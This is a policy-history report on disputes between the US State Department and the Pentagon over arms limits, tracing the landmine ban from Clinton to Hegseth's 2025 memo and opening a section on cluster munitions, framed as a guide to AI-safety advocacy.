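# State Department Arms-Control Positions Against the Pentagon: The Record and What It Predicts for AI Safety

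## Who argues for arms limits inside the US government, and who decides?

Arms control limits, by treaty or national policy, the weapons a country may build, test, keep, sell or use. In the United States, the president decides whether to accept a limit, and the Senate must also agree if it is a treaty. Several departments argue over the question first. The State Department, which conducts diplomacy, often favors a limit because allies want it or because it would bind rivals too. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) has to fight with whatever weapons remain, and often objects.

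Disputes of this kind began with nuclear tests in the 1950s and later extended to biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. They now matter outside arms control because some AI safety advocates are counting on the State Department to press for limits on AI. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on which officials attend which meetings.

### The offices that speak for limits

State's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs handled much of the department's arms-control work during the Cold War. Since 1999 State has also had bureaus devoted to arms control, which report to an under secretary for arms control and international security. The department's legal adviser also has a say, because many disputes are about what an existing treaty forbids.

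The State Department has not always favored arms limits. *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2001) records a discussion among officials who had worked on arms control under presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton. In it, Carl Kaysen, President Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, recalled that the State Department's leaders had no interest in the 1963 nuclear test ban and worried about its effect on NATO and West Germany. The White House and the defense secretary pushed for the ban. In this report, "the arms-control side" therefore means whichever offices argued for the limit in a given dispute.

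From 1961 to 1999 those offices often included a separate body, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-297* (1961) created it and put its director in an awkward position. The director was the principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state, but worked under the secretary's direction. The director also had no guaranteed seat on the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets the heads of the main security departments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*, the NSC's members by law are the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury. Others attend at the president's invitation.

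In 1975 a House bill would have made the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) a member of the National Security Council. The Pentagon replied that the director should attend "by invitation", and only when the council discussed arms control, according to *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1975), a file of White House papers at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The bill would also have required a statement of each large weapons program's effect on arms control. State and ACDA wanted to offer Congress a compromise on those statements. Henry Kissinger, then both national security adviser and secretary of state, sided with the Pentagon against his own department.

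Eight years later, Congress gave the director part of what the bill had proposed. Under *Public Law 98-202* (1983), the director "shall attend" every NSC meeting on weapons procurement, arms sales, the defense budget or arms control, which was much more than the Pentagon had been willing to allow. ACDA's presence in a meeting could affect the decision. Thomas Graham, ACDA's acting director in 1993, told the diplomatic oral-history project ADST that he alone among the second-ranking officials opposed a new round of nuclear tests. His dissent sent the question to the cabinet, which also split, so it went to President Clinton. Without a separate ACDA, the deputies, including State's, would have unanimously supported testing.

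A seat did not guarantee influence, as Dalton's dissertation *Armed for Arms Control?* argues at length. Morton Halperin, a Pentagon official in the 1960s, remembered ACDA as "in and out" of the preparations for the first strategic arms talks and absent from the serious meetings.

In October 1998, Congress authorized ACDA's absorption into the State Department, which took place on April 1, 1999, according to the department's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control*. The same legislation removed a passage, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, on the need for a "central organization" with primary responsibility for the field. ACDA's functions passed to the secretary of state. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Decision Directives*, a June 1998 directive allowed State's under secretary to attend NSC meetings on arms control, but only at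 the president's discretion. By 2004, according to the State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*, that official had a right to communicate with the president "through the Secretary of State", so an arms-control official who disagreed with the secretary no longer had a guaranteed way to reach the president independently.

### The Pentagon's two voices

The secretary of defense speaks for the Pentagon, with the help of a civilian policy staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, made up of a chairman and the heads of the armed services, advise both the secretary and the president. An older version of the National Security Council statute, *50 USC 402*, let the chairman attend council meetings as the council's principal military adviser, subject to the president's direction.

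The Pentagon's civilian leaders and the Joint Chiefs can disagree about arms limits, and either may be the more reluctant. Kaysen told Daalder and Destler that in 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was among the strongest supporters of a test ban, while the Joint Chiefs opposed it. Twenty years later the positions had reversed. Admiral Jonathan Howe, who worked under Reagan first at State and then for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, found that State and the chiefs often held similar positions, while the defense secretary's civilian staff differed from both. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, worked to keep State and the chiefs close. He had breakfast with the chiefs before each trip to Moscow and promised to accept nothing that worried them without checking with them first. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, tolerated the meetings on condition that he attended them all.

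So "the Pentagon opposed it" can describe different situations, because a president with the chiefs' consent can overrule a defense secretary without overruling the military.

### One proposal, from working group to Senate

Suppose a State Department bureau wants the United States to help negotiate a ban on a type of incendiary shell that the Army stocks.

The bureau first needs the support of its own department. Colleagues who manage relations with an ally may object that the ally uses the shell, and the secretary may prefer to save a request to the president for another issue. If the secretary agrees, the proposal enters the interagency process, a series of committees where departments settle on a common position or refer the dispute to a higher level. The lowest committee is a working group of assistant secretaries or their staff. NSC staff usually run it, though under Reagan, State chaired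 most of the arms-control groups. Any department can delay the proposal by asking for another study or refusing to approve the wording. The Pentagon will consult the Joint Chiefs, who will ask the Army, which will ask the officers in charge of the shell.

Halperin described to Daalder and Destler how that chain worked in 1968. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked for the Pentagon's view of a ban on biological weapons. The Pentagon passed the question down to the Army's biological-weapons staff, who answered that they could accept no limits. The Army's chief saw no reason to oppose his own staff, and the other chiefs did not interfere in an Army program, so the refusal went back up unchanged. McNamara was running a war and would not ask President Johnson to overrule the chiefs for what he considered Rusk's cause. Rusk would not ask either, and the idea went no further.

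In 1969 President Nixon's NSC staff asked for a list of options with their pros and cons. This time the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had to answer the president in person, and he conceded that the military would lose something but could live without the weapons. Nixon gave them up. Halperin calls this his own version of the history, and the president had changed as well as the procedure. Still, it plausibly explains why it is easier to refuse in writing than in person.

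If the working group cannot agree on the shell, the question goes to the deputies committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials. One stubborn dissenter can push it higher, as Graham did. More often someone gives way, and the group sends up a weakened text that more senior officials have no reason to reopen. The national security adviser's staff can also leave the item off the agenda.

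The principals come next: the secretaries of state and defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a few others, with the national security adviser in the chair. They can settle the matter, trade it for something else or put it off. Elisa Harris, who served on Clinton's NSC staff, told Daalder and Destler that Clinton's advisers liked to bring him agreed views and spare him hard choices, especially those against the Pentagon. The agencies spent nine to twelve months considering whether the treaty banning chemical weapons ruled out certain military uses of riot-control agents such as tear gas. Lawyers at every agency except the Pentagon thought it did, but Harris saw a reluctance to put the question to the president, and her memos "never got any boxes checked". The national security adviser, Tony Lake, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had to step in before the agencies could settle it.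 John Holum, a former director of ACDA, was more forgiving. He said that arms control by then involved thousands of details, that no president could rule on them all, and that the biggest questions did get proper attention.

The president can say yes, no or not yet. Kaysen thought a president who wants to change the chiefs' minds needs a defense secretary willing to do the work. Halperin added that the chiefs would "fall on their sword" over only a few issues, while on many others they only want the president to know their opinion. He said presidents must learn to tell which is which. A president who can't will give way more often than necessary.

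Negotiation begins once a proposal is approved. The U.S. Code makes the secretary of state responsible for preparing and managing it, but the departments still have to agree on the delegation's instructions, and a department that lost the argument in Washington can reopen it over the wording. The Pentagon also sends its own people. Raymond Garthoff, a former member of the delegation to the Nixon-era strategic arms talks, recalled that the Pentagon's civilians and the Joint Chiefs each had private communications home. Even a clear presidential decision can stall at this stage. Harris said that in 1993 Clinton decided, despite resistance from every agency, to seek more openness about sites that could make biological weapons, and that seven years later the agencies' reluctance was still holding up the talks.

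A likely place to negotiate over the shell would be the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva and add separate protocols on particular weapons. They have dealt with mines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

Once negotiators finish a text, the president can sign it, refuse to sign it, or sign it and never send it to the Senate. The United States becomes a party only after the Senate gives its advice and consent, by a two-thirds vote of the senators present, and the president ratifies the treaty. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to hold hearings, the majority leader can decline to schedule a vote, and senators can attach conditions. Officials who lost the argument inside the government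 sometimes continue it in the Senate. Kaysen recalled that John McCone, the CIA director in 1963, sent someone to help a Senate subcommittee gather testimony against the test ban that the president was seeking.

The Joint Chiefs' opinion carries so much weight mainly because of the Senate. If they formally object to a treaty, its opponents have a military witness, and few senators want to vote against one. The chiefs' silence also hurts a treaty, because its supporters then have no general to quote. Presidents therefore offer the chiefs concessions in advance to win their consent. Garthoff recalled the White House bargaining with the chiefs in 1963 over "safeguards", a package to make up for the nuclear tests they would lose. David Aaron, who worked on the later strategic arms talks, said that giving the chiefs something became the customary last step of any arms-control negotiation. The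 chiefs' active support helps even more. When they wrote in 1968 that a proposed agreement on strategic arms would improve American security, the Pentagon endorsed State's proposal to the president.

### Treaties, directives and memos

The US could stop using the shell without a treaty. The president could sign a directive ordering the military to stop, or the secretary of defense could issue a policy memo to the same effect. All three approaches might have the same practical result on the day of signature, but they would differ later.

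A ratified treaty binds the country toward other governments. A later president can leave it under its withdrawal clause, as George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002, but has to give notice and deal with the other parties' reaction. A presidential directive binds the departments until a president signs another. The 1998 directive on State's under secretary, for example, amended one that Clinton had signed on his first day in office. A department's own memo is weaker still, since any later secretary of defense can replace it without asking State. If Congress writes a limit into law, only another act of Congress can remove it.

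Presidents cannot choose freely among these. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section, no action under the arms-control statute or any other act may "obligate" the United States to limit its forces in a militarily significant way except through the treaty power or further legislation. A binding, militarily significant limit therefore needs two thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses. A directive needs only the president's signature, which makes it tempting to a president who wants to act quickly but also easy for a successor to revoke.

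### How to score a dispute

The score for how often the arms-control side prevailed includes only disputes in which both sides' positions are on record, in documents, testimony or participants' accounts. A dispute is a win if the president adopted the arms-control side's position while another agency was on record against it. It is a partial win if the president adopted part of that position, such as giving up the shell everywhere except at sea. It is a loss if the president decided the other way, or never decided and the weapon stayed in use. A later defeat in the Senate does not turn a win into a loss, because the score measures the contest between agencies.

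Each gain then gets a separate mark for whether it survived the next change of party in the White House. Without that mark, a directive that lasted three years would look the same as a treaty that lasted thirty.

The rule is unavoidably biased because it can only identify disputes that left a record. Holum told Daalder and Destler that arms-control issues very rarely reached even the deputies in the Clinton years. Halperin observed that when a White House asks agencies to report their differences, they learn to hide them by all signing a paper that has a paragraph for each agency. Some of the missing cases are wins for State. Allen Holmes, who ran arms control at State under Reagan, once took wording that the Pentagon's staff had rejected to a party at the British embassy, where he got their boss, Richard Perle, to approve it in the men's room. Other missing cases are proposals that a junior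 official dropped because he expected the Army to object. Nobody can count these dropped proposals, and they may outnumber all the recorded disputes.

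## Why has the United States stayed outside the Ottawa landmine treaty?

An antipersonnel landmine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on it or touches it. Armies lay mines to slow attacking soldiers, and mines left behind keep killing farmers and children for decades. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. It had 166 members before several countries recently withdrew. The United States has never joined, although President Clinton called for eliminating these mines in 1994, before most U.S. allies did.

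Much of the argument in Washington has been about the difference between "dumb" and "smart" mines, both of which the treaty bans. A dumb mine stays live until someone triggers or removes it. A smart mine destroys itself after a set time, and if that fails, it goes dead when its battery runs down. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998), American smart mines lasted four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and of 32,000 tested, only one missed its set time, by an hour. The Pentagon therefore argued that its smart mines had no part in the humanitarian disaster caused by landmines.

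### From the UN speech to the May 1996 policy

Karl Inderfurth, an ambassador at the US mission to the United Nations, told ADST how the idea of eliminating landmines reached President Clinton. In July 1993, Inderfurth and Madeleine Albright, who headed the mission, visited Cambodia and Somalia. According to their briefing papers, there was one mine victim for every 236 Cambodians. They wrote a UN resolution against mine exports and strengthened it each year. The 1994 version called for the "eventual elimination" of mines, a phrase that a British diplomat had called a gimmick when Inderfurth first mentioned it to him. Inderfurth said this version took a great deal of work in the NSC's committees. Clinton repeated the call in his speech to the General Assembly that September.

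The word "eventual" set no date, and the State Department was in no hurry to set one. Chester's *Influence and Outcome* (1999), a master's thesis by an Army officer, covers the next twenty months in detail. In January 1995 State published *Hidden Killers*, a report on the harm mines did around the world. *Hidden Killers* blamed indiscriminate use by others and presented American practice as the standard. At the CCW talks that opened in Vienna that September, State's negotiators proposed that all mines should be detectable, that mines scattered from a distance should self-destruct, and that the rules should cover civil wars. American smart mines could meet all these conditions.

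Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, whose legislation had stopped American mine exports since 1992, also wanted to suspend American use of mines. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to House members to oppose the suspension. Congress passed a one-year moratorium anyway, to begin in 1999, and Clinton signed it in early 1996. By then American troops were in Bosnia, where buried mines threatened them as well as local farmers.

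After returning from Angola in early March 1996, Albright warned Clinton, Shalikashvili and Defense Secretary William Perry in a letter that the current policy would not rid the world of mines in their lifetimes. She reportedly told Bobby Muller, head of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, that the president had written "I agree with you" in the margin. A supporter of a ban leaked the letter to the *New York Times*, which reported on March 17 that Shalikashvili had ordered the chiefs to review their opposition. The heads of the Army and the Marine Corps fought hardest to keep some mines, while the Air Force and Navy had less use for them. A Pentagon official quoted Shalikashvili as "inclined to eliminate" all mines.

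In the same article, Timothy Connolly, the second-ranking civilian in the Pentagon's special operations office, openly dissented, saying mines belonged in the same category as chemical weapons. His office wanted an immediate ban with very few exceptions, such as the defense of South Korea. On April 3, fourteen retired generals and admirals (fifteen by some accounts) published a letter calling antipersonnel mines "not essential" and urging Clinton to lead the way to a ban. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Two weeks later, the Pentagon told Connolly to pack and leave by five o'clock.

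The Pentagon's offer changed several times that spring. In April its officials and the NSC staff suggested giving up all antipersonnel mines in 2010, with exceptions until then for Korea, the Persian Gulf and rescue missions. By May 10 the offer no longer included that date. On May 16, with the chiefs beside him, Clinton announced that the United States would give up dumb mines everywhere except Korea. It would destroy those not needed for Korea or training by the end of 1999. The military could keep smart mines until an international agreement banned them, and Clinton promised to seek that agreement as soon as possible.

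Chester calls this essentially no change, which is a little harsh, since the United States destroyed 1.5 million dumb mines within sixteen months. But Clinton had mostly accepted what the chiefs were willing to give up. Their review had already shown that the services could spare those mines. One defense official told reporters that mines were "clearly" no longer a critical part of the arsenal, and that the only serious worries about a moratorium had been over Korea and, much less, the Persian Gulf.

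### Geneva or Ottawa?

Clinton now needed somewhere to negotiate the ban he had promised. The CCW talks had ended in May 1996 with a stricter protocol on mines but no ban, and several governments had lost patience. In October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, challenged them to complete a full ban by the end of 1997. The alternative to Canada's talks was the Conference on Disarmament, a 61-member body in Geneva that also works by consensus. Its members included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which all made mines and mostly stayed away from the Canadian talks.

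In early 1997, the Clinton administration chose to seek a landmine ban through negotiations in Geneva and capped the American stockpile. According to *U.S. Seeks Global Land Mine Ban*, a military news report from DVIDS, Robert Bell of the NSC staff described the cap as a guarantee during the period when arms control was meant to reduce the stockpile to zero.

State and ACDA were as wary of the Canadian process as the Pentagon was. Kirkey, in *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*, drew on interviews with negotiators from State, the Pentagon, ACDA and the NSC staff. One State participant recalled that in the summer of 1996 the department wanted any declaration from Ottawa to be non-binding. The official considered a deadline such as 2000 "wholly artificial" and at odds with American security commitments.

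Ralph Earle, ACDA's deputy director, gave the best argument for Geneva in a speech there on July 31, 1997, which Wurst quotes at length in *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. Earle said that more than half the conference's members had not associated themselves with the Canadian effort. Those countries accounted for at least half of the world's past activity with mines, he said, and a treaty without them would do nothing about the source of the mines.

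Earle's problem was that the Geneva conference was producing nothing and had not even agreed on an agenda for the year. Its one step on mines was to appoint an Australian ambassador to consult about whether to hold talks, and a Syrian delegate had to leave the room so that the others could reach consensus on the appointment. Wurst also pointed out that China and France joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than two decades after it opened for signature, so a treaty can start without important countries and gain them later.

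Meanwhile, more governments joined Canada's process. In June, 97 of them, including 13 of NATO's 16 members, signed a declaration in Brussels committing themselves to a ban treaty by December. In Washington, 164 House members asked Clinton to join them. Leahy and the Republican senator Chuck Hagel had 57 cosponsors for a bill to end new deployments of antipersonnel mines from 2000, except in Korea. The administration began another review in July and announced on August 18 that it would take part in the final negotiations, which were to begin in Oslo two weeks later.

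### What the United States asked for in Oslo

The American delegation arrived with five amendments. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington research group critical of the Pentagon's position, lists them:

- an exception for Korea
- an exception for American "mixed" mine systems
- an optional delay of nine years
- a clause that would let a member opt out of the treaty
- permission to sign with reservations

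The delegation presented them as a package that the others had to accept whole if they wanted an American signature.

Mixed systems scatter antipersonnel mines among antitank mines to stop enemy soldiers from disabling the antitank mines. A soldier's weight does not set off an antitank mine, so soldiers could otherwise walk up and disable it. The Oslo draft allowed antitank mines and "anti-handling devices", which explode when somebody tampers with the mine. Other countries' antitank mines had such devices built in or attached. The Americans proposed that a separate antipersonnel mine should count as an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an antitank mine.

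Jo-Anne Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997), a report on the conference, recounts that nobody could define "near" and that one negotiator compared the idea to painting the word "dog" on a cow.

The Joint Chiefs did give some ground. In his *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997), Clinton thanked them for changing their positions "not once but 3 times". He did not list the changes, but they can be roughly inferred from the two demands he said remained. One concerned the mixed systems. The other had been for a Korean exception and was now for time, until 2006, to find a replacement for the mines there. He did not mention the earlier demands for an opt-out clause and the right to make reservations. *Time* reported that the proposals would have protected the Korean mines for 19 more years, but Clinton's date makes it nine.

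People who had followed the talks closely told Velin that the American position had not really changed in a year and a half, because the different combinations of delay, exceptions and withdrawal rights would all have had the same effect. Late in the conference Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long delay, but the campaigners and the firmest pro-ban governments denounced even that.

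The other governments had several reasons to refuse exceptions. Countries full of mines wanted a clear ban. Russia and China were not going to sign any clear ban soon, so a weaker text would have gained one important signature at most. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* also raises the issue of fairness, since an exception for smart mines would have spared an expensive weapon made mainly in the United States while banning the cheap ones that poor countries could make themselves.

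The voting rules also mattered. Unlike the CCW, the Oslo conference could adopt changes by a two-thirds majority. African states made up about a third of the participants and united against concessions, which kept the United States from reaching two thirds. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands, but they were far too few. The American delegation withdrew its proposals rather than lose a vote. On September 17 Clinton announced that he could not sign. The conference adopted the treaty anyway, and 122 countries signed it in December.

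By the rule set out earlier, this is a loss for the arms-control side, and the Joint Chiefs were the main reason. A retired four-star general told Time that Clinton "couldn't take on the Chiefs", and the magazine wrote that the Senate would never have approved the treaty over their objections. That is probably right, since even the Leahy-Hagel bill, which exempted Korea, had only 57 cosponsors, ten short of the 67 votes a treaty may need. But Senate opposition doesn't fully explain why Clinton didn't sign, because a president can sign a treaty and wait years for a friendlier Senate. Clinton said he would not give up the mines while American soldiers might need them.

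### Was the State Department on the other side?

Chester asks why the campaign to ban landmines failed in May 1996 despite having a sympathetic president, a famous cause, good press and the support of 14 retired generals. A central part of his explanation is that State and the Pentagon stood together, which left the campaigners no split to exploit. State never offered more in the CCW talks than the Pentagon would allow, and no office in the government acted as the campaign's partner.

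The rest of Chester's explanation is that Clinton had conflicting "roles". As a politician he liked the idea of a ban, but as commander in chief he had to answer for soldiers' lives. He was also running for reelection against Bob Dole, who had been wounded in the Second World War, after a bitter fight with the military over gay servicemembers, and few voters were likely to abandon him over mines. Muller and Jones got ten minutes with him at a White House dinner, where Muller's foundation had paid $60,000 for a table. Muller reported afterward that Clinton supported a ban but feared a break with the military.

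Chester's thesis may be biased, because the Army paid for his studies and he writes as someone who takes the value of mines for granted. He also relied mostly on newspapers and published documents, which seldom show what officials said in private. His own account includes a UN ambassador who wrote to the president against the policy and a Pentagon official who lost his job over it. Still, he is persuasive about the State Department as an institution in 1996. Secretary of State Warren Christopher praised Leahy in public, while his department's negotiators pursued limits that did not restrict American smart mines.

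He is less persuasive about 1997, which his detailed analysis does not cover. By then Albright was secretary of state. The Los Angeles Times reported that some State and White House officials, whom it did not name, had argued against the Pentagon that September. They said it was foolish to oppose the ban and that the mines did too much human and political damage, whatever their military value.

Two diplomats' recollections show how much views within the department could differ. Inderfurth, who led the American observers at the signing ceremony in Ottawa, told ADST that "we actually got ahead of ourselves". The mission in New York had persuaded other governments to take a ban seriously, but its own government could not accept one. He blamed the military's reservations, especially about Korea, and in 2001 he still expected the United States to sign eventually.

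Robert Beecroft, who was second in charge of State's political-military bureau from 1998, defended the refusal to join without reservation. He said the treaty's drafters had ignored the North Korean army, which most of them never had to think about. He thought the rule on mixed systems was a red herring. By his account, the treaty required a wire between an antitank mine and the mines guarding it, while the American systems used a radio link that worked just as well. He considered many of the campaigners anti-American and doubted that the treaty had led to the removal of a single mine.

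Beecroft took up his post after the decision, so he witnessed the bureau's later thinking, not the argument in September 1997. His predecessors had at least promoted a ban in public. Thomas McNamara, who headed the bureau in 1996, spoke in favor of an international ban that December, according to the Acronym Institute. But other diplomats shared Beecroft's view. Alan Blinken, the ambassador in Brussels, told Belgium's foreign minister that he would sign the treaty immediately if Belgium sent 37,000 soldiers to replace the Americans in Korea.

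Inderfurth had come to the issue by reading about landmine victims in Cambodia and Somalia, while Beecroft had come to it through a bureau that deals with the Pentagon every day. That may explain much of the difference between them. The Pentagon faced a divided State Department in 1997.

### Did the military need the mines?

The Pentagon's case depended heavily on Korea. About a million North Korean soldiers faced a much smaller force that included 37,000 Americans, and Seoul was 27 miles from the border. A Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that mines would not stop an invasion but would slow it until other weapons arrived. Perry said in April 1996 that without mines, thousands of soldiers and tens of thousands of civilians would die. The military also wanted its mixed systems for defense against armored attacks anywhere, including on the border between Iraq and Kuwait.

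The retired officers answered that a ban would not make American troops weaker or less safe, because modern forces had enough other weapons. According to Wurst, the signers included former commanders of US forces in Korea. A study published by the Red Cross and endorsed by 55 former military personnel from 19 countries also found the value of antipersonnel mines "questionable". In July 1997 two campaigning groups reviewed US Army records from Korea and Vietnam and concluded that mines had seriously endangered American soldiers.

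However, the officers assured Clinton in their letter that a ban would not affect antitank mines. The Oslo negotiations showed that it would, because American antitank mines were packed with antipersonnel mines. The officers also did not explain how they would slow a North Korean attack without antipersonnel mines. Jones himself stood with Clinton in May 1996 to support a policy that kept the mines in Korea, and in September 1997 he agreed to advise on finding replacements.

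Outside Korea, the next two decades mostly supported the retired officers' position. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), the United States used antipersonnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, despite long wars there and in Iraq. But neither war involved a massed invasion across a fortified border, so neither tested the argument for keeping mines in Korea. Presidents Obama and Biden, who wanted to move toward the treaty, also kept an exception for Korea.

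The Pentagon also objected to the treaty's definition of a mine. The Oslo draft covered any mine "designed" to explode near a person, while the CCW protocol covered only those "primarily" designed to. Pentagon briefers said in July 1997 that without "primarily" the definition could cover 35 weapon systems, including bombs and missiles. Campaigners considered the word a loophole because a government could keep a mine by saying it had another main purpose. Britain had already reclassified one of its mines as a weapon for closing runways.

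### From the 2006 pledge to the 2024 transfers

Clinton kept open the possibility of joining. In May 1998 his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, wrote to Leahy that the United States would stop using antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003, and that it would sign the treaty by 2006 if it found "suitable alternatives" to antipersonnel mines and to the mixed systems. In exchange, according to Leklem's *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First* (1998), Leahy agreed to support repealing the moratorium due to start the following February, even though the moratorium was law and the promise to sign was conditional. He reasoned that a commitment to sign mattered more than a single year without mines.

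The condition also left the Pentagon in charge of finding the alternatives that would oblige the country to sign. By January 2001, it had spent about $150 million and had two candidate alternatives. According to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Urges Bush to Sign Ottawa Convention*, the Pentagon acknowledged that the first would not comply with the treaty. The second was a mine that a soldier set off by remote control, which the treaty allows, but it could be modified so that the victim set it off. Clinton left the decision on both to George W. Bush, and on his last full day in office urged him to keep moving toward membership.

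In February 2004 the Bush administration dropped the aim of joining the treaty, promised to stop using dumb mines of every kind after 2010, and kept smart ones indefinitely. The State Department's political-military bureau presented the policy to the public. A Bush administration official quoted by the Arms Control Association called the CCW protocol the "most appropriate and responsible avenue" for balancing the safety of soldiers and civilians.

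Obama reversed course only after a five-year review. In June 2014 American diplomats told a meeting of treaty members in Mozambique that the United States would no longer make or acquire antipersonnel mines. According to Just Security, they also promised to look "diligently" for a way to join and announced a new Pentagon study of doing without the mines. In September Obama banned their use outside Korea and began destroying those not needed to defend it. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel, who as a senator had written the 1997 bill with Leahy, publicly supported the change. A presidential directive set out the policy in January 2016.

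President Trump canceled that directive after four years, in January 2020, and had the Pentagon write a replacement, the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020). The new policy let combatant commanders authorize smart mines anywhere in the world in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, provided the mines destroyed themselves within 30 days. In a statement quoted in AFP's *Trump lifts US restrictions on anti-personnel landmines* (2020), the White House relied on a Pentagon finding that Obama's limits could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage".

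In April 2021, according to Janes, a Pentagon spokesman defended Trump's policy, saying that withholding mines "irresponsibly risks American lives". Later the same day the press secretary, John Kirby, called the answer accurate but said the policy was under review. In June 2022 Biden reversed the policy, bringing back most of Obama's limits, including the Korean exception and the goal of joining the treaty. This time the president's memorandum came first, and the Pentagon issued its instructions for carrying it out nine months later.

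Biden then made an exception to his own policy. In November 2024 he agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member that had promised never to acquire them. Twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center, his administration approved a second batch. The mines were self-destructing, and the administration called the transfer a limited exception. The transfer also ended the export moratorium that had held since 1992, the oldest American restriction on these weapons.

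### Hegseth's memo of December 2, 2025

In his second term, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and again told the Pentagon to write the policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth carried this out in a memo to the department's officials and commanders (Department of War, 2025). He ordered a review within 90 days and issued an interim policy that took effect immediately.

Hegseth gave the State Department a small part in the review. His under secretary for policy was to consult other departments, "especially" State, about help with clearing explosives, the destruction of conventional weapons and the humanitarian demining program. Hegseth did not ask for State's views on whether, where or when American forces should use mines. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, by contrast, was to work with commanders on what they lacked and report within 45 days.

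Hegseth also specified most of the policy in advance. He expected it to set no geographic limits, let commanders authorize the use of mines and continue the development of new systems. Much of the interim text repeats the 2020 memo word for word. But in 2020 the Pentagon was still getting rid of its remaining dumb mines, while Hegseth limited destruction to mines that no longer work or are unsafe. The military may therefore keep functional dumb mines that it has promised not to use.

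Even so, the policy does not restore the pre-1994 position, because Hegseth kept the commitment not to use dumb mines and the 30-day limit on smart ones. The commitment on dumb mines covers even Korea, where the Joint Chiefs had insisted in 1996 on keeping them. Hegseth also reaffirmed American obligations under the CCW protocol, which State's negotiators completed in 1996 and the United States later ratified.

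The 90 days ran out on March 2, 2026. No final policy appears to have been published, and the interim policy applies until the secretary signs a replacement. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) treats the restrictions as already rolled back, and in practice they are. In March 2026, according to FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, weapons experts reported that the United States had scattered antitank mines over a village near Shiraz, Iran. The treaty does not ban antitank mines, but this was the first major American use of them since 1991.

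State's remaining responsibility was also shrinking. The department had long paid for much of the world's mine clearance, and American diplomats regularly cited that funding when others criticized the United States for staying outside the treaty. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the department ended or let expire nearly 100 security assistance programs in 2025, including demining.

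### The countries that left

Some of the treaty's own members have recently come to support the Pentagon's old argument. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine. Like South Korea in 1997, they face a larger army across a land border and have little room to retreat, and they want the option of using mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce them.

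Other members replied at their annual meeting in Geneva that mines are as indiscriminate as ever and that the harm to civilians far outweighs any military use. Abramson reports that the meeting expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, wording that New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, considered too weak. About 160 countries remain in the treaty. The five departures are good evidence that governments that fear an invasion want mines, and their generals have very likely thought about it carefully. They are weaker evidence that mines would stop or even much delay a Russian invasion, because none of the five countries has faced one since the treaty was written.

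Ukraine's war supports an objection the United States raised in Oslo, where it wanted a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked. The final text does not let a country at war leave until the fighting ends. In July 2025 Ukraine, which had already accepted American mines, announced that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members rejected this because the text has no provision for suspension.

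## Why did the United States reject the cluster munitions convention?

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions, which the American military considered essential. The United States refused to join, and the State Department defended the refusal. Leaked cables from 2008 show the department's diplomats trying to keep the treaty from hindering American forces.

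A cluster munition is a bomb, missile, rocket or artillery shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. A single weapon can hit many targets over a wide area. Some bomblets don't explode when they land, and these are then about as dangerous to a farmer or a child as a landmine.

### How many bomblets are left behind?

The number of duds is the number of bomblets multiplied by the failure rate. The American-made M26 rocket holds 644 bomblets, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*. The failure rate is harder to establish. Some manufacturers claim 2 to 5 percent for American stocks, while mine-clearance specialists often report 10 to 30 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024).

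| Failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Duds from one M26 rocket | Duds from 1,000 rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | The Pentagon's 2008 standard | 6 | 6,440 |
| 5% | Top of the manufacturers' range | 32 | 32,200 |
| 10% | Bottom of the clearance specialists' range | 64 | 64,400 |
| 30% | Top of the clearance specialists' range | 193 | 193,200 |

Bomblets fail more often when they are old, land in mud or catch in trees, so the failure rate in combat may be higher than the rate measured on a test range.

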